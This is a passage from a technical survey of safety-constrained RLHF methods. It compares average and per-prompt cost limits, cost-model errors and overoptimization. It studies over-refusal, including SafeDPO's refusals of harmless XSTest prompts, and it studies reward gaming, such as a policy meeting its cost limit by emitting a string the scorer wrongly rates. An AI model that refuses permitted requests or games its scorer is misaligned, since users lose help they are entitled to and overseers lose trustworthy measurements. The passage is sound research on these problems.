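In an invented batch of ten answers, nine are benign and score −2 each, and one is harmful and scores +4. The average is −1.4, above the limit of −3. Training then turns the harmful answer into a refusal that scores −4. All ten answers are now harmless, but the average is −2.2, which is still over the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising. Unless the refusal's score can fall to −12, the benign answers' scores have to fall too, for example through added warnings, vaguer advice or refusals.

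| Batch | Average cost | Average of positive costs only |
|---|---|---|
| Nine answers at −2, one at +4 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| Harmful answer repaired to −4 | −2.2 | 0 |
| Harmful answer repaired, benign answers lowered to about −2.9 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer left at +4, benign answers lowered to about −3.8 | −3.0 | 0.4 |

Lowering any answer's cost by one point lowers the average by 0.1, whether the change removes harm or makes a harmless answer more cautious. A policy can therefore meet the limit without repairing the harmful answer if it makes the benign answers cautious enough. If the limit is loosened to 0, the original batch already meets it, so $\lambda$ falls toward zero and so does the penalty on the harmful answer.

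All ten answers get equal credit, but they can change by different amounts. A benign answer changes only if the policy can produce a lower-scoring alternative, and the reward and the KL penalty both work against the change. Safe RLHF showed that the pressure doesn't always do visible damage under this same limit, but it persists while the average is over the limit, even when no harmful answers remain.

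If the limit counts only positive costs, as in the last column, the pressure ends as soon as the harmful answer is repaired. Changing only the condition that turns the penalty on doesn't have this effect. For example, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies a fixed penalty when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit, so it still limits the average.

### Rectified Policy Optimization and per-prompt limits

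Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this trade between prompts "safety interference" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, they rename it "safety compensation" and say it leaves some responses "overly restrictive while others remain unsafe".

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), restores the limit on every response. It replaces each cost $c$ with $c^+ = \max(c, 0)$, which is zero for every harmless response. Since $c^+$ is never negative, one response can't offset another, and the average of $c^+$ is zero only if no response has a positive cost. For a given penalty weight, the policy maximizes

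$$J_R(\pi) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[c^+(x,y)\right]$$

At each RePO training step, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the cost model classifies each answer as safe or unsafe. For safe answers, the update uses only the reward. For unsafe answers, it uses the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, divided by $1 + \lambda$ to keep the update's size stable. Safe RLHF applies this division to every answer, so at $\lambda = 5$ the reward has one sixth of its usual weight even on harmless prompts, where RePO keeps it at full weight.

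The weight $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the batch's average positive cost, up to a cap, and never falls. It isn't a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense. Because $\mathbb{E}[c^+]$ can't go below zero, no policy can meet the limit with a margin, so Slater's condition fails and a finite equilibrium value for $\lambda$ isn't guaranteed. A weight that never falls would be dangerous under an average limit, but here it has no direct effect on answers that the cost model scores as safe.

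Peng and colleagues trained two models, using the released Beaver reward and cost models for both training and evaluation. The results on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF were as follows:

| Starting model | Training | Safe responses | Average cost | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 43.99% | 6.24 | |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | −12.50 | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.08% | −13.85 | +1.01 |
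| Llama-3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 41.59% | 7.51 | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | −6.92 | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | 91.46% | −12.43 | +0.16 |

RePO was safer and scored higher on helpfulness in both cases. The training logs fit the explanation. With an average limit, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training, compared with only a few under RePO.

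The average costs are harder to reconcile with the idea that the pressure to reduce costs stops at zero. RePO doesn't reward reducing costs below zero, yet its average costs were lower than Safe RLHF's. This is probably because a model that learns to replace harmful answers with very cautious ones also becomes more cautious elsewhere. That caution may be appropriate on these prompts, since they come from a safety dataset.

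Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the rectified cost alone, but the Llama runs differed in other ways. RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's. Safe RLHF's multiplier also couldn't fall below 1, so its penalty continued after the average cost had met the limit of 0. A multiplier that could fall to zero might have put less pressure on harmless answers.

RePO's objective therefore reduces the pressure on harmless behavior, but the experiments don't establish that the trained models refuse fewer harmless requests. The tests used PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and another 418 instructions involving physical danger, hate speech, controversial topics or malicious requests. They don't measure over-refusal or unrelated skills.

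### SafeDPO and the exclusion of unsafe responses

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, also return to the original limit on every response, but they remove the penalty weight altogether. They keep the reward unchanged when $c \le 0$ and set it to minus infinity otherwise. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } c(x,y) > 0 \end{cases}$$

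As with Khalifa and colleagues' yes-or-no rules, lowering the cost of an already safe response has no further benefit. The formula requires the reference model to have some chance of responding safely to every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a refusal is always safe, so the method can be feasible even when refusing is the only safe option.

To train toward this policy without a reward model or a cost model, they adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), a supervised method that learns from pairs of responses. DPO gives each response a score of $s(y) = \beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ and raises the score of the preferred response relative to the other. SafeDPO changes the pairs before training:

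- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two change places.
- If both responses are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the loss also includes a safety margin $\Delta$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(s(y_{\text{safe}}) - s(y_{\text{unsafe}}) - \Delta\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. In theory the margin doesn't change the optimal policy, because a policy that never gives unsafe responses already has an infinite gap between the two scores. But the margin does affect finite training, where a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

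Kim and colleagues measured over-refusal, which Peng and colleagues did not. They used XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound harmful, and 200 harmful prompts. They used GPT-5.1 to judge the responses and counted both partial and full refusals.

| Training method | Which response it favors | Refusals of harmless prompts | Harmless responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
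| DPO for helpfulness | The more helpful one | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on filtered pairs | The more helpful one, using only pairs where it is safe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO for harmlessness | The less harmful one | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | Higher reward, under an average cost limit | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | Any safe one over an unsafe one, then the more helpful one | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, and Safe RLHF refused 8. But SafeDPO gave no harmful responses to the 200 harmful prompts, while Safe RLHF gave 31. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the hard constraint, which they say may make the model cautious when a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one.

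The other rows complicate that explanation. DPO for harmlessness favors the less harmful response even when both are safe. SafeDPO removes that pressure, yet it refused more harmless prompts. SafeDPO differs from DPO on filtered pairs only in adding the swapped pairs and the margin. In a swapped pair, the safe response is labeled as preferred although people found the other one more helpful, and on a harmful request that safe response is often a refusal. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. If so, the over-refusal comes from how the policy generalizes from its training data, and adding harmless prompts that sound harmful might reduce it without loosening the limit. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the swapped pairs from that of the margin.

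In a human evaluation on 100 safety-related questions, helpfulness fell from 0.868 before safety training to 0.499 with SafeDPO and 0.497 with Safe RLHF. Many of those questions called for a refusal, which is safe but unhelpful, so the decrease doesn't measure lost competence. The reported benchmarks don't cover skills unrelated to safety, such as mathematics or programming.

### HC-RLHF and confidence in the average

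Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the average limit but require evidence that the model meets it. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the policy under a deliberately pessimistic condition:

$$\bar{c} + K s \le d$$

Here $\bar{c}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the sampled responses' costs, and $K$ grows with the required confidence and shrinks with the number of samples. After training, the developer measures the model's cost on held-out prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

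The added term changes which answers receive the most pressure. Relative to a plain average, the credit for slightly lowering the cost $c_i$ of one response is

$$1 + K\,\frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{s}$$

In the ten-answer batch, take $K = 0.5$, roughly what HC-RLHF's formula gives for 90 percent confidence, 128 responses per batch and 4,000 held-out prompts. Before the repair, lowering the harmful answer's cost earns a credit of 2.5 and lowering a benign answer's cost earns 0.83, so the method concentrates on the harmful answer more than an average limit does. After the repair, the benign answers have the highest costs in the batch, and the credit for lowering them rises to 1.17. Making the refusal even more cautious would widen the spread, so its credit is −0.5 and the change would count against the policy. The pessimistic cost is −1.9, further from the limit of −3 than the plain average of −2.2.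 HC-RLHF thus pushes harder on harmless answers once the harmful ones are gone.

In the experiments, this did not make the models less helpful than those trained with Safe RLHF. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the HC-RLHF version of Llama-3.2-3B for helpfulness 55 percent of the time and the Safe RLHF version 30 percent, with ties on the rest. For harmlessness, the figures were 46 and 29 percent. The researchers also trained models at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

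In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, every trained model passed the safety test and was safe on a larger held-out set. This is consistent with the promised failure rate of at most 10 percent, although a method that failed exactly 10 percent of the time would still have a 4 percent chance of no failures in 30 trials.

The guarantee covers only the average cost, so individual responses can still be harmful, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues also left out the part of Safe RLHF's training that ties a cost of zero to human safety labels, so a limit of zero has no fixed meaning in their experiments.

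Rejecting a model can protect existing abilities, because the developer may return to the reference model instead of deploying one that failed the test. But the test measures only harmfulness, so a model that refuses everything would pass. The main experiments compare helpfulness and harmlessness but do not test over-refusal or unrelated skills.

### Limits on the whole cost distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's costs with the reference model's across the whole distribution. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), ranks each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares costs at the same rank. If the policy's cost is no higher at any rank, the policy is at least as safe across the whole distribution, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance.

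Since two distributions may each be better at different ranks, RAD uses a softer condition. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost below which a fraction $q$ of the policy's responses fall, and define $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ in the same way for the reference model. The policy must satisfy

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\left(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\right) dq \ge \kappa$$

The function $w$ sets how much each part of the distribution counts, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement.

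With uniform weights, a policy that is no worse at any rank meets this condition exactly when its average cost is at least $\kappa$ below the reference model's, so the condition puts the same pressure on harmless answers as an average limit does. In the ten-answer batch, lowering the average cost from −1.4 to −3 corresponds to $\kappa = 1.6$. The repair lowers it by 0.8, and most of the remaining 0.8 must come from the benign answers.

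The condition also ignores any rank at which the policy gets worse. If the benign answers fall to about −3.8, the batch meets the condition even if the harmful answer rises from +4 to +10, whereas that increase would count toward an average limit. The researchers acknowledge that the condition doesn't by itself establish dominance, but they report that such reversals typically shrink toward zero as training converges.

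Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a weighting that counts only the highest costs, for instance the worst tenth. In the example, repairing the harmful answer lowers the average cost of the worst tenth from +4 to −2, an improvement of 6. If $\kappa$ is 6 or less, that repair satisfies the constraint. If $\kappa$ is 7, all the benign answers must also fall to −3, because they are now the worst cases. Weighting the worst cases therefore protects benign behavior only if repairing the harmful answers is enough to reach $\kappa$.

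The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings of RAD and compared the results with Safe RLHF. The starting model's average cost was about 0, so they matched RAD's required improvement of 10 with a limit of −10 for Safe RLHF. The cost model rated 93 percent of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 92 percent for uniform RAD and 97 percent for the CVaR version. GPT-4o-mini also compared responses to HarmBench, a set of attack prompts not used in training. It preferred uniform RAD in 38.0 percent of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 39.8 percent. When the CVaR version was compared with Safe RLHF, it preferred the CVaR version in 28.6 percent and Safe RLHF in 24.9 percent.

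The CVaR model gave more safe responses than Safe RLHF but had a higher average cost, as one would expect if it reduced its worst costs without making already safe answers much safer. But putting less pressure on safe answers didn't raise its helpfulness reward. CVaR was one of three weightings that won fewer reward comparisons against Safe RLHF, which the researchers interpret as a tradeoff for avoiding risk. The main experiments don't measure over-refusal or unrelated skills, so they don't show whether the CVaR model retained more of its original behavior.

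### Whether stricter limits make a model more cautious

SafeDPO's 12.4 percent figure supports the objection that per-prompt limits encourage refusal when the model is uncertain, because a single bad answer counts as a violation. The usual reply is that a per-prompt limit stops penalizing a response once it is safe, while an average limit may never stop. Which effect is larger depends on how the cost model scores harmless answers relative to zero.

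The earlier question about storing medicines safely illustrates both effects. The cost model mistakenly gave the full answer a cost of 0.5 and the partial answer 0.1, while the refusal scored −1. With $\beta = 1$, different penalties lead to the following policies:

| Penalty | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All costs count, $\lambda = 5$ | 2.0% | 3.5% | 94.5% |
| Only positive costs count, $\lambda = 5$ | 32.4% | 57.3% | 10.4% |
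| Only positive costs count, $\lambda = 15$ | 0.7% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| No response may have a positive cost | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At the same $\lambda$, counting only positive costs leads to far fewer refusals, because the refusal gains nothing from scoring below zero. The policy mostly moves to the partial answer, which the cost model scores as nearly harmless. But a hard limit allows only the refusal, and RePO moves toward that result if its penalty weight keeps rising. The objection is therefore correct when the cost model scores a harmless answer as harmful.

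Now suppose the cost model scores all three responses one point lower, so that both answers correctly score below zero. Under an average limit with $\lambda = 5$, the model still refuses 94.5 percent of the time, because only the differences in cost matter. Under a hard per-prompt limit, it refuses 2.1 percent of the time, the same as with no safety penalty. A per-prompt limit therefore changes the model's behavior much less than an average limit when the cost model is right, but can change it much more when the cost model is wrong.

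This advantage also depends on setting the limit at the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. Lowering a per-prompt limit from 0 to −3 as a precaution would turn all nine benign answers in the ten-answer batch into violations, since each scores −2.

Even with accurate costs, a per-prompt limit stops only the direct pressure, and learning to refuse harmful prompts can still make a model refuse harmless ones. To isolate the effect of the limit, researchers would need to train the same model twice on the same data, with the same learning rate and range of $\lambda$, counting all costs in one run and only positive costs in the other. They would then compare the two models on harmless prompts and unrelated tasks. Peng and colleagues came closest to the training half of this experiment, and Kim and colleagues tested for over-refusal.

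## Building the cost model, and how its errors reach the policy

The cost model's ranking of responses to the same prompt sets the direction of each update, and its zero point determines whether the run counts as over the limit. Both come from human judgments and contain errors.

### The two parts of the loss

For each pair of responses, let $y^+$ be the one that crowdworkers judged more harmful and $y^-$ the other. Let $s = +1$ for a response labeled harmful and $s = -1$ for one labeled safe. Dai and colleagues train the Safe RLHF cost model to minimize

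$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(c(x,y^+) - c(x,y^-)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(s^+ c(x,y^+)\right) + \log \sigma\left(s^- c(x,y^-)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the usual preference loss, which doesn't set a zero point and can even leave each prompt with a different one. The second term sets a common zero point. It treats zero as the score of an imaginary borderline response and trains the model to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below.

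The researchers measured how often the cost model ranked a pair correctly and how often it put a response on the correct side of zero:

| Cost model | Correct ranking | Correct safety classification |
|---|---|---|
| Preference term only, round 1 data | 69.5% | 55.4% |
| Both terms, round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Both terms, round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Both terms, round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Both terms, data from all rounds | 70.44% | 85.83% |

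Without the safety labels, the cost model's zero point separates safe responses from harmful ones little better than chance. Adding the labels also improved ranking accuracy by about 5 points. But training reduced harm much less when Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier, which learns only from the labels, as the cost. A classifier only has to put each response on the correct side of the boundary, so its scores may not reliably show which of two harmful responses is worse.

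The drop from 95.62 to 84.54 percent doesn't show that the second cost model was worse. Each round used new prompts and responses, so the test sets almost certainly differed. Later rounds included attack prompts, and a safer policy makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining cases were probably harder to classify.

The ranking errors matter most under an average limit, which rewards any decrease in cost. With 75 percent accuracy, the cost model assigns the lower cost to the more harmful response in one pair out of four. Part of this error reflects the crowdworkers' disagreements about safety.

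### Why most flagged responses can be harmless

The effect of a 14 percent error rate depends on how many responses are harmful. Suppose a policy gives 900 harmless responses and 100 harmful ones, and the cost model misclassifies 14 percent of each. It flags 126 harmless responses and 86 harmful ones, so 59 percent of the flagged responses are harmless.

The proportion gets worse as training succeeds. The first and last rows below use roughly the rates of harmful responses that crowdworkers found for Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3:

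| Harmful responses per 1,000 | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Harmless share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 531 | 457 | 66 | 13% |
| 100 | 86 | 126 | 59% |
| 25 | 22 | 137 | 86% |

The same cost model is therefore a useful guide at the start of a run but a poor one near the end. This matters most for methods that penalize only positive costs, because they act only on the flagged responses. The effect is smaller when the penalty grows with the score and harmless responses score lower than harmful ones. If flagged harmless responses average +1 and flagged harmful ones +6, the harmless responses in the middle row account for only 20 percent of the total penalty. A hard limit on every response doesn't reduce the effect in this way, since it excludes a response at +0.1 just as it excludes one at +10.

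The calculation also assumes that errors are scattered evenly, but in practice they follow patterns. Four of these patterns affect the policy differently: a constant bias, false alarms on sensitive words, errors on responses unlike the training data, and rare extreme errors.

### Constant bias and false alarms

If the cost model adds the same amount $b$ to every score, the constraint $J_C(\pi) + b \le d$ is equivalent to $J_C(\pi) \le d - b$, so a constant bias shifts the limit. This has no effect at a fixed $\lambda$, because the differences between responses stay the same, but $\lambda$ changes during training. In the earlier example about storing medicines, a bias of +0.9 under a limit of 0 acts like a limit of −0.9, and refusals rise from 26 to 92 percent. A bias of more than 1 makes the limit infeasible, and $\lambda$ keeps growing.

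This error is the easiest to repair. A developer can have people label a sample of responses, estimate the bias and move the limit by the same amount. If the bias depends only on the prompt, as when a cost model adds two points whenever a request mentions poison, the developer can move the limit by the average bias. Such a bias raises the scores of a refusal and a full answer equally, so it doesn't favor either on that prompt. Without the correction, though, it raises the average cost, which increases the pressure to reduce cost on every other prompt.

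False alarms on words in the response do more damage because they change how responses are ranked. If the cost model adds an error $e$ to a useful answer but not to the refusal, the answer's odds against the refusal are multiplied by $\exp(-\lambda e/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, an error of half a point divides them by 148. Moving the limit can lower $\lambda$ but can't restore the correct ranking. A policy trained against such scores will tend to avoid the penalized words, which could produce vaguer medical advice, or harmful advice in politer language.

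### The CS-RLHF audit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (CS-RLHF) gives the most detailed criticism of the Safe RLHF cost model. In one of its examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The response says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith, and the Safe RLHF cost model scores it 0.80, on the harmful side. In another, someone wants sensitive information from government databases. The response refuses and calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical", but still scores 0.70. The researchers attribute both scores to keywords.

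They also tested the cost model on 1,000 labeled examples from the Safe RLHF data. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Their own cost model, trained on the same data for comparison, flagged only 22 safe responses and missed 8 unsafe ones.

These results imply that the Safe RLHF model was 57.8 percent accurate, compared with 84 to 96 percent in its developers' tests. A gap that large on the same kind of data could come from a scoring mismatch, such as a different input format or checkpoint. The model caught every unsafe response but also flagged nine in ten safe ones, a pattern that a constant upward bias would also produce. Peng and colleagues got a more plausible result from a released Beaver cost model, which rated 44 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses as safe, close to the 47 percent that Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers had found on a different set of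 prompts.

The auditors have a rival model to promote, and they wrote or selected much of that model's usual training data to include safe responses that contain sensitive words. They also label as unsafe any response containing information that could assist misuse, whatever the user's purpose, so a cost model trained on their labels may penalize legitimate answers about chemistry or computer security.

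*Certifiable Safe RLHF* adds the theoretical objection that comparisons can push a safe response's score above zero. If a safe response is repeatedly compared with an even safer one, the preference term raises its score, and a prompt with many responses has far more comparisons than responses, so the comparisons can outweigh the safety labels. In the paper's example, a safe response ends up at +0.1. But the example counts each safety label once per response, whereas the Safe RLHF loss includes both responses' labels in every comparison. With that corrected, and the safer response held at −0.9 as in the example, the other response settles at −0.45, which is correctly below zero. The paper also calculates a loss of 12.2 for a correctly scored pair, but only because it reverses Safe RLHF's convention for which response is more harmful. Under the original convention, the loss is about 0.44.

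The more important question is whether the false alarms harmed the trained policy. The researchers tested this by swapping the cost model and the training objective separately, then having people judge the responses to prompts from their own collection:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful | Safe but unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% | 4.8% |
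| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 65.6% | 9.7% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 70.3% | 63.0% | 7.3% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 93.6% | 90.3% | 3.3% |

Replacing only the cost model made more responses safe and more of them useful, but it also doubled the share that were safe but unhelpful. If false alarms had been teaching the policy to refuse, the better cost model should have reduced that share. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model approved only 18 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses, while people accepted 221 of them and 225 of the CS-RLHF policy's. The audit is therefore good evidence that the choice of cost model matters for safety, but weak evidence that keyword errors destroyed competence in this case.

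### How the policy outruns its cost model

Even an accurate cost model becomes less reliable during training, because the policy it scores keeps changing. Write the learned cost as $c = c^* + e$, where $c^*$ is the harm that people would find and $e$ is the error. If the two are uncorrelated under the current policy, the rate formula from Latham and Moharrami splits into two parts:

$$-\frac{d J_C(\pi_\lambda)}{d\lambda} = \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}(c^*) + \mathrm{Var}(e)\right]$$

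Part of the measured improvement is a real reduction in harm, and the rest is movement toward responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. Suppose the variance of true harm starts at 4 and the variance of the cost model's error is 1. Then 80 percent of the measured improvement is real. Once the policy has stopped giving harmful responses and the variance of true harm has fallen to 0.25, with the error variance still at 1, only 20 percent is real, and the rest is overoptimization of the cost.

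The errors also grow when the policy produces text unlike anything in the cost model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues measured this for reward models, using their larger "gold" model as the standard. They called a response supported if every token in it could plausibly appear at that point in the reward model's training data. The smaller reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91 percent of comparisons between supported responses, but on only 58.10 percent between unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. A cost model learns from the same kind of data in the same way, so it probably has the same weakness, although the experiment didn't include one.

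The obvious remedy is to label the policy's latest responses and retrain the cost model on them. Dai, Pan and colleagues did this in each round of Safe RLHF. Each round of labeling took about three weeks, including quality control, while the training took 10 to 20 hours. The policy improved over the rounds, and retraining plausibly helped. But its effect was not measured, because the prompts and the cost limit also changed and no run continued with the old cost model for comparison.

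Retraining also changes what the cost model learns. Both responses were safe in 41 percent of the pairs in the first round and 83 percent by the third, because the policy had become safer. By then, most comparisons trained the cost model to rank one harmless response above another, and when the constraint limits average cost, those rankings push harmless answers toward caution. Keeping harmful examples from earlier rounds in the data would at least preserve the boundary between safe and harmful responses.

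Early stopping, which Safe RLHF also used, takes fewer resources. Dai and colleagues chose the stopping point using a small human evaluation and a pair of reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds. This can catch damage that the evaluation covers. But those models were trained on the same crowdworkers' judgments of similar responses, so they may miss the same problems as the cost model they are used to check. Stopping early also can't correct a cost model that was wrong from the first step.

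Another option is to train an ensemble of several models and treat their scores as less reliable when they disagree. Dai, Chen and colleagues tried two versions with four reward models each, one that penalized disagreement and one that used the lowest reward. Both were among the baselines that most often failed to prevent overoptimization. Models trained on the same data can all score the same unfamiliar response too highly, in which case they don't disagree and the ensemble misses the error.

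For costs, the equivalent of taking the lowest reward in an ensemble is taking the highest cost, which can increase false alarms. If four cost models each wrongly flag 14 percent of harmless responses, and their errors are independent, taking the highest score wrongly flags 45 percent. If their errors are identical, the rate stays at 14 percent, but the ensemble adds nothing. Averaging the scores would avoid the extra false alarms but miss more harm.

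### Behavior-supported regularization

Dai, Chen and colleagues' own method keeps the policy within the region where the reward model has data. They train one network to do two things, score responses and predict the next token in the reward model's training data. Let $b(a \mid s)$ be that predicted probability of token $a$ after the text $s$. The method then changes the critic's target for the value of adding $a$:

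$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right] & \text{if } b(a \mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{if } b(a \mid s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. A token that the training data would never contain gets $Q_{\min}$, regardless of the reward model's score for the finished response. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values once the policy has stopped using unsupported ones. Because a neural network almost never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, any practical version needs a small probability cutoff.

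A KL penalty instead restricts the policy by its distance from the reference model. This may exclude good responses that the reward model can score accurately and allow bad ones that it can't. In the experiments, the behavior-supported method reached the highest gold reward with reward models of all three sizes, and it still avoided overoptimization at KL distances where the KL-penalized runs had begun to fail. However, the experiments used synthetic preferences from a model, which are more consistent than people's and therefore easier to learn.

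Applying the idea to a cost model would mean giving unsupported tokens the highest cost, so the choice of data would be critical to preserving pretrained abilities. Safety data contains many refusals, so refusals are well supported. But it may contain no proofs, poems or computer programs, in which case the rule would give even a correct proof a high cost because it is unfamiliar. Dai, Chen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a prompt is so far outside the data that no response to it is supported. Using the rule safely would require either a broad dataset or applying the rule only to prompts that the cost model's data covers.

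### Rare extreme errors

A cost model that is accurate on almost every response can still distort the policy through a few very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can't always prevent this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper studies rewards, but its central theorem applies to any score with a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

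In a hypothetical case, a policy's responses have an average cost of +2, above the limit of 0. One response in a million is a meaningless string that the cost model wrongly scores at −10,000. If the policy learns to give that string once in 5,000 responses, the average cost falls to 0 and the run meets its limit, even though the other 4,999 responses are as harmful as before. The KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.0009, so the KL penalty is negligible. If the mistaken score were −10, the policy would have to give the string one time in six to meet the limit, at a divergence of about 1.9.

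By the theorem, if the score is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the score is light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small change in the average. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

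Whether this happens in practice depends on how the reward scores are distributed and whether training finds the extreme errors. The researchers scored tens of thousands of random or generated texts with two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated, and the best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the reward by about 0.02. Training may also miss an extreme error even if one exists. A run of 300 steps with 128 responses each has about a 4 percent chance of sampling a one-in-a-million string.

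Yet overoptimization is common even with reward models that appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. In their example, errors are large for responses of middling quality and zero for all others. The highest scores then go to middling responses with large favorable errors, and selecting for ever higher scores brings true quality back to average. A cost model that is reliable on obvious cases and noisy on borderline ones could fail this way without any extreme scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extended the theory to errors that depend on the goal. In the independent case, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the two can even be negatively correlated among the top scores.

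A more direct reply replaces the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which for an order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$\mathcal{D}_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right]$$

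The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and higher orders put more weight on responses whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the invented case, the order-2 divergence is 0.039, about 45 times the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails where a limit on the KL divergence does not. In their experiments, which added heavy tails to the rewards or attacked them with chosen tokens, higher orders kept the learned reward closer to the gold reward.

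The Rényi penalty guards against exploiting rare strings, but it doesn't help against collapse into refusal, because a refusal isn't rare enough to trigger it. In the example about storing medicines, constant refusal has the same divergence, about 3.0, at every Rényi order.

Bounding the scores is simpler, but low and high costs need different treatment. Cutting off very low costs loses almost nothing, since a harmless response doesn't need to become more harmless. Penalizing only positive costs, as RePO does, has this effect automatically. Cutting off very high costs would keep one false score of +1,000 from adding nearly 8 points to the average of a 128-response batch and driving up $\lambda$ for every prompt. But real harm can also be extreme, and with a low cap, instructions for a weapon would count no more than an insult. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about a trading program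 with clipped profits, which has no incentive to avoid huge losses.

### Scoring the output instead of the request

Some errors come from the question the scorer has to answer. In refusal training, developers decide from the request whether the model should comply, and reward it for making the right choice. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI moved away from this approach for GPT-5. They tested o3, an earlier model trained with refusals, on two versions of a question about an igniter circuit that asked for the same technical details. The model answered the neutrally worded version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

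Safe-completion training scores the response with two models, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One rates its safety $s$ under a written policy, and the other rates its helpfulness $h$. The reward is $h \cdot s$. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and offering a safer alternative. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior so that the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm. The policy therefore allows an overview of how car thieves operate but not detailed instructions.

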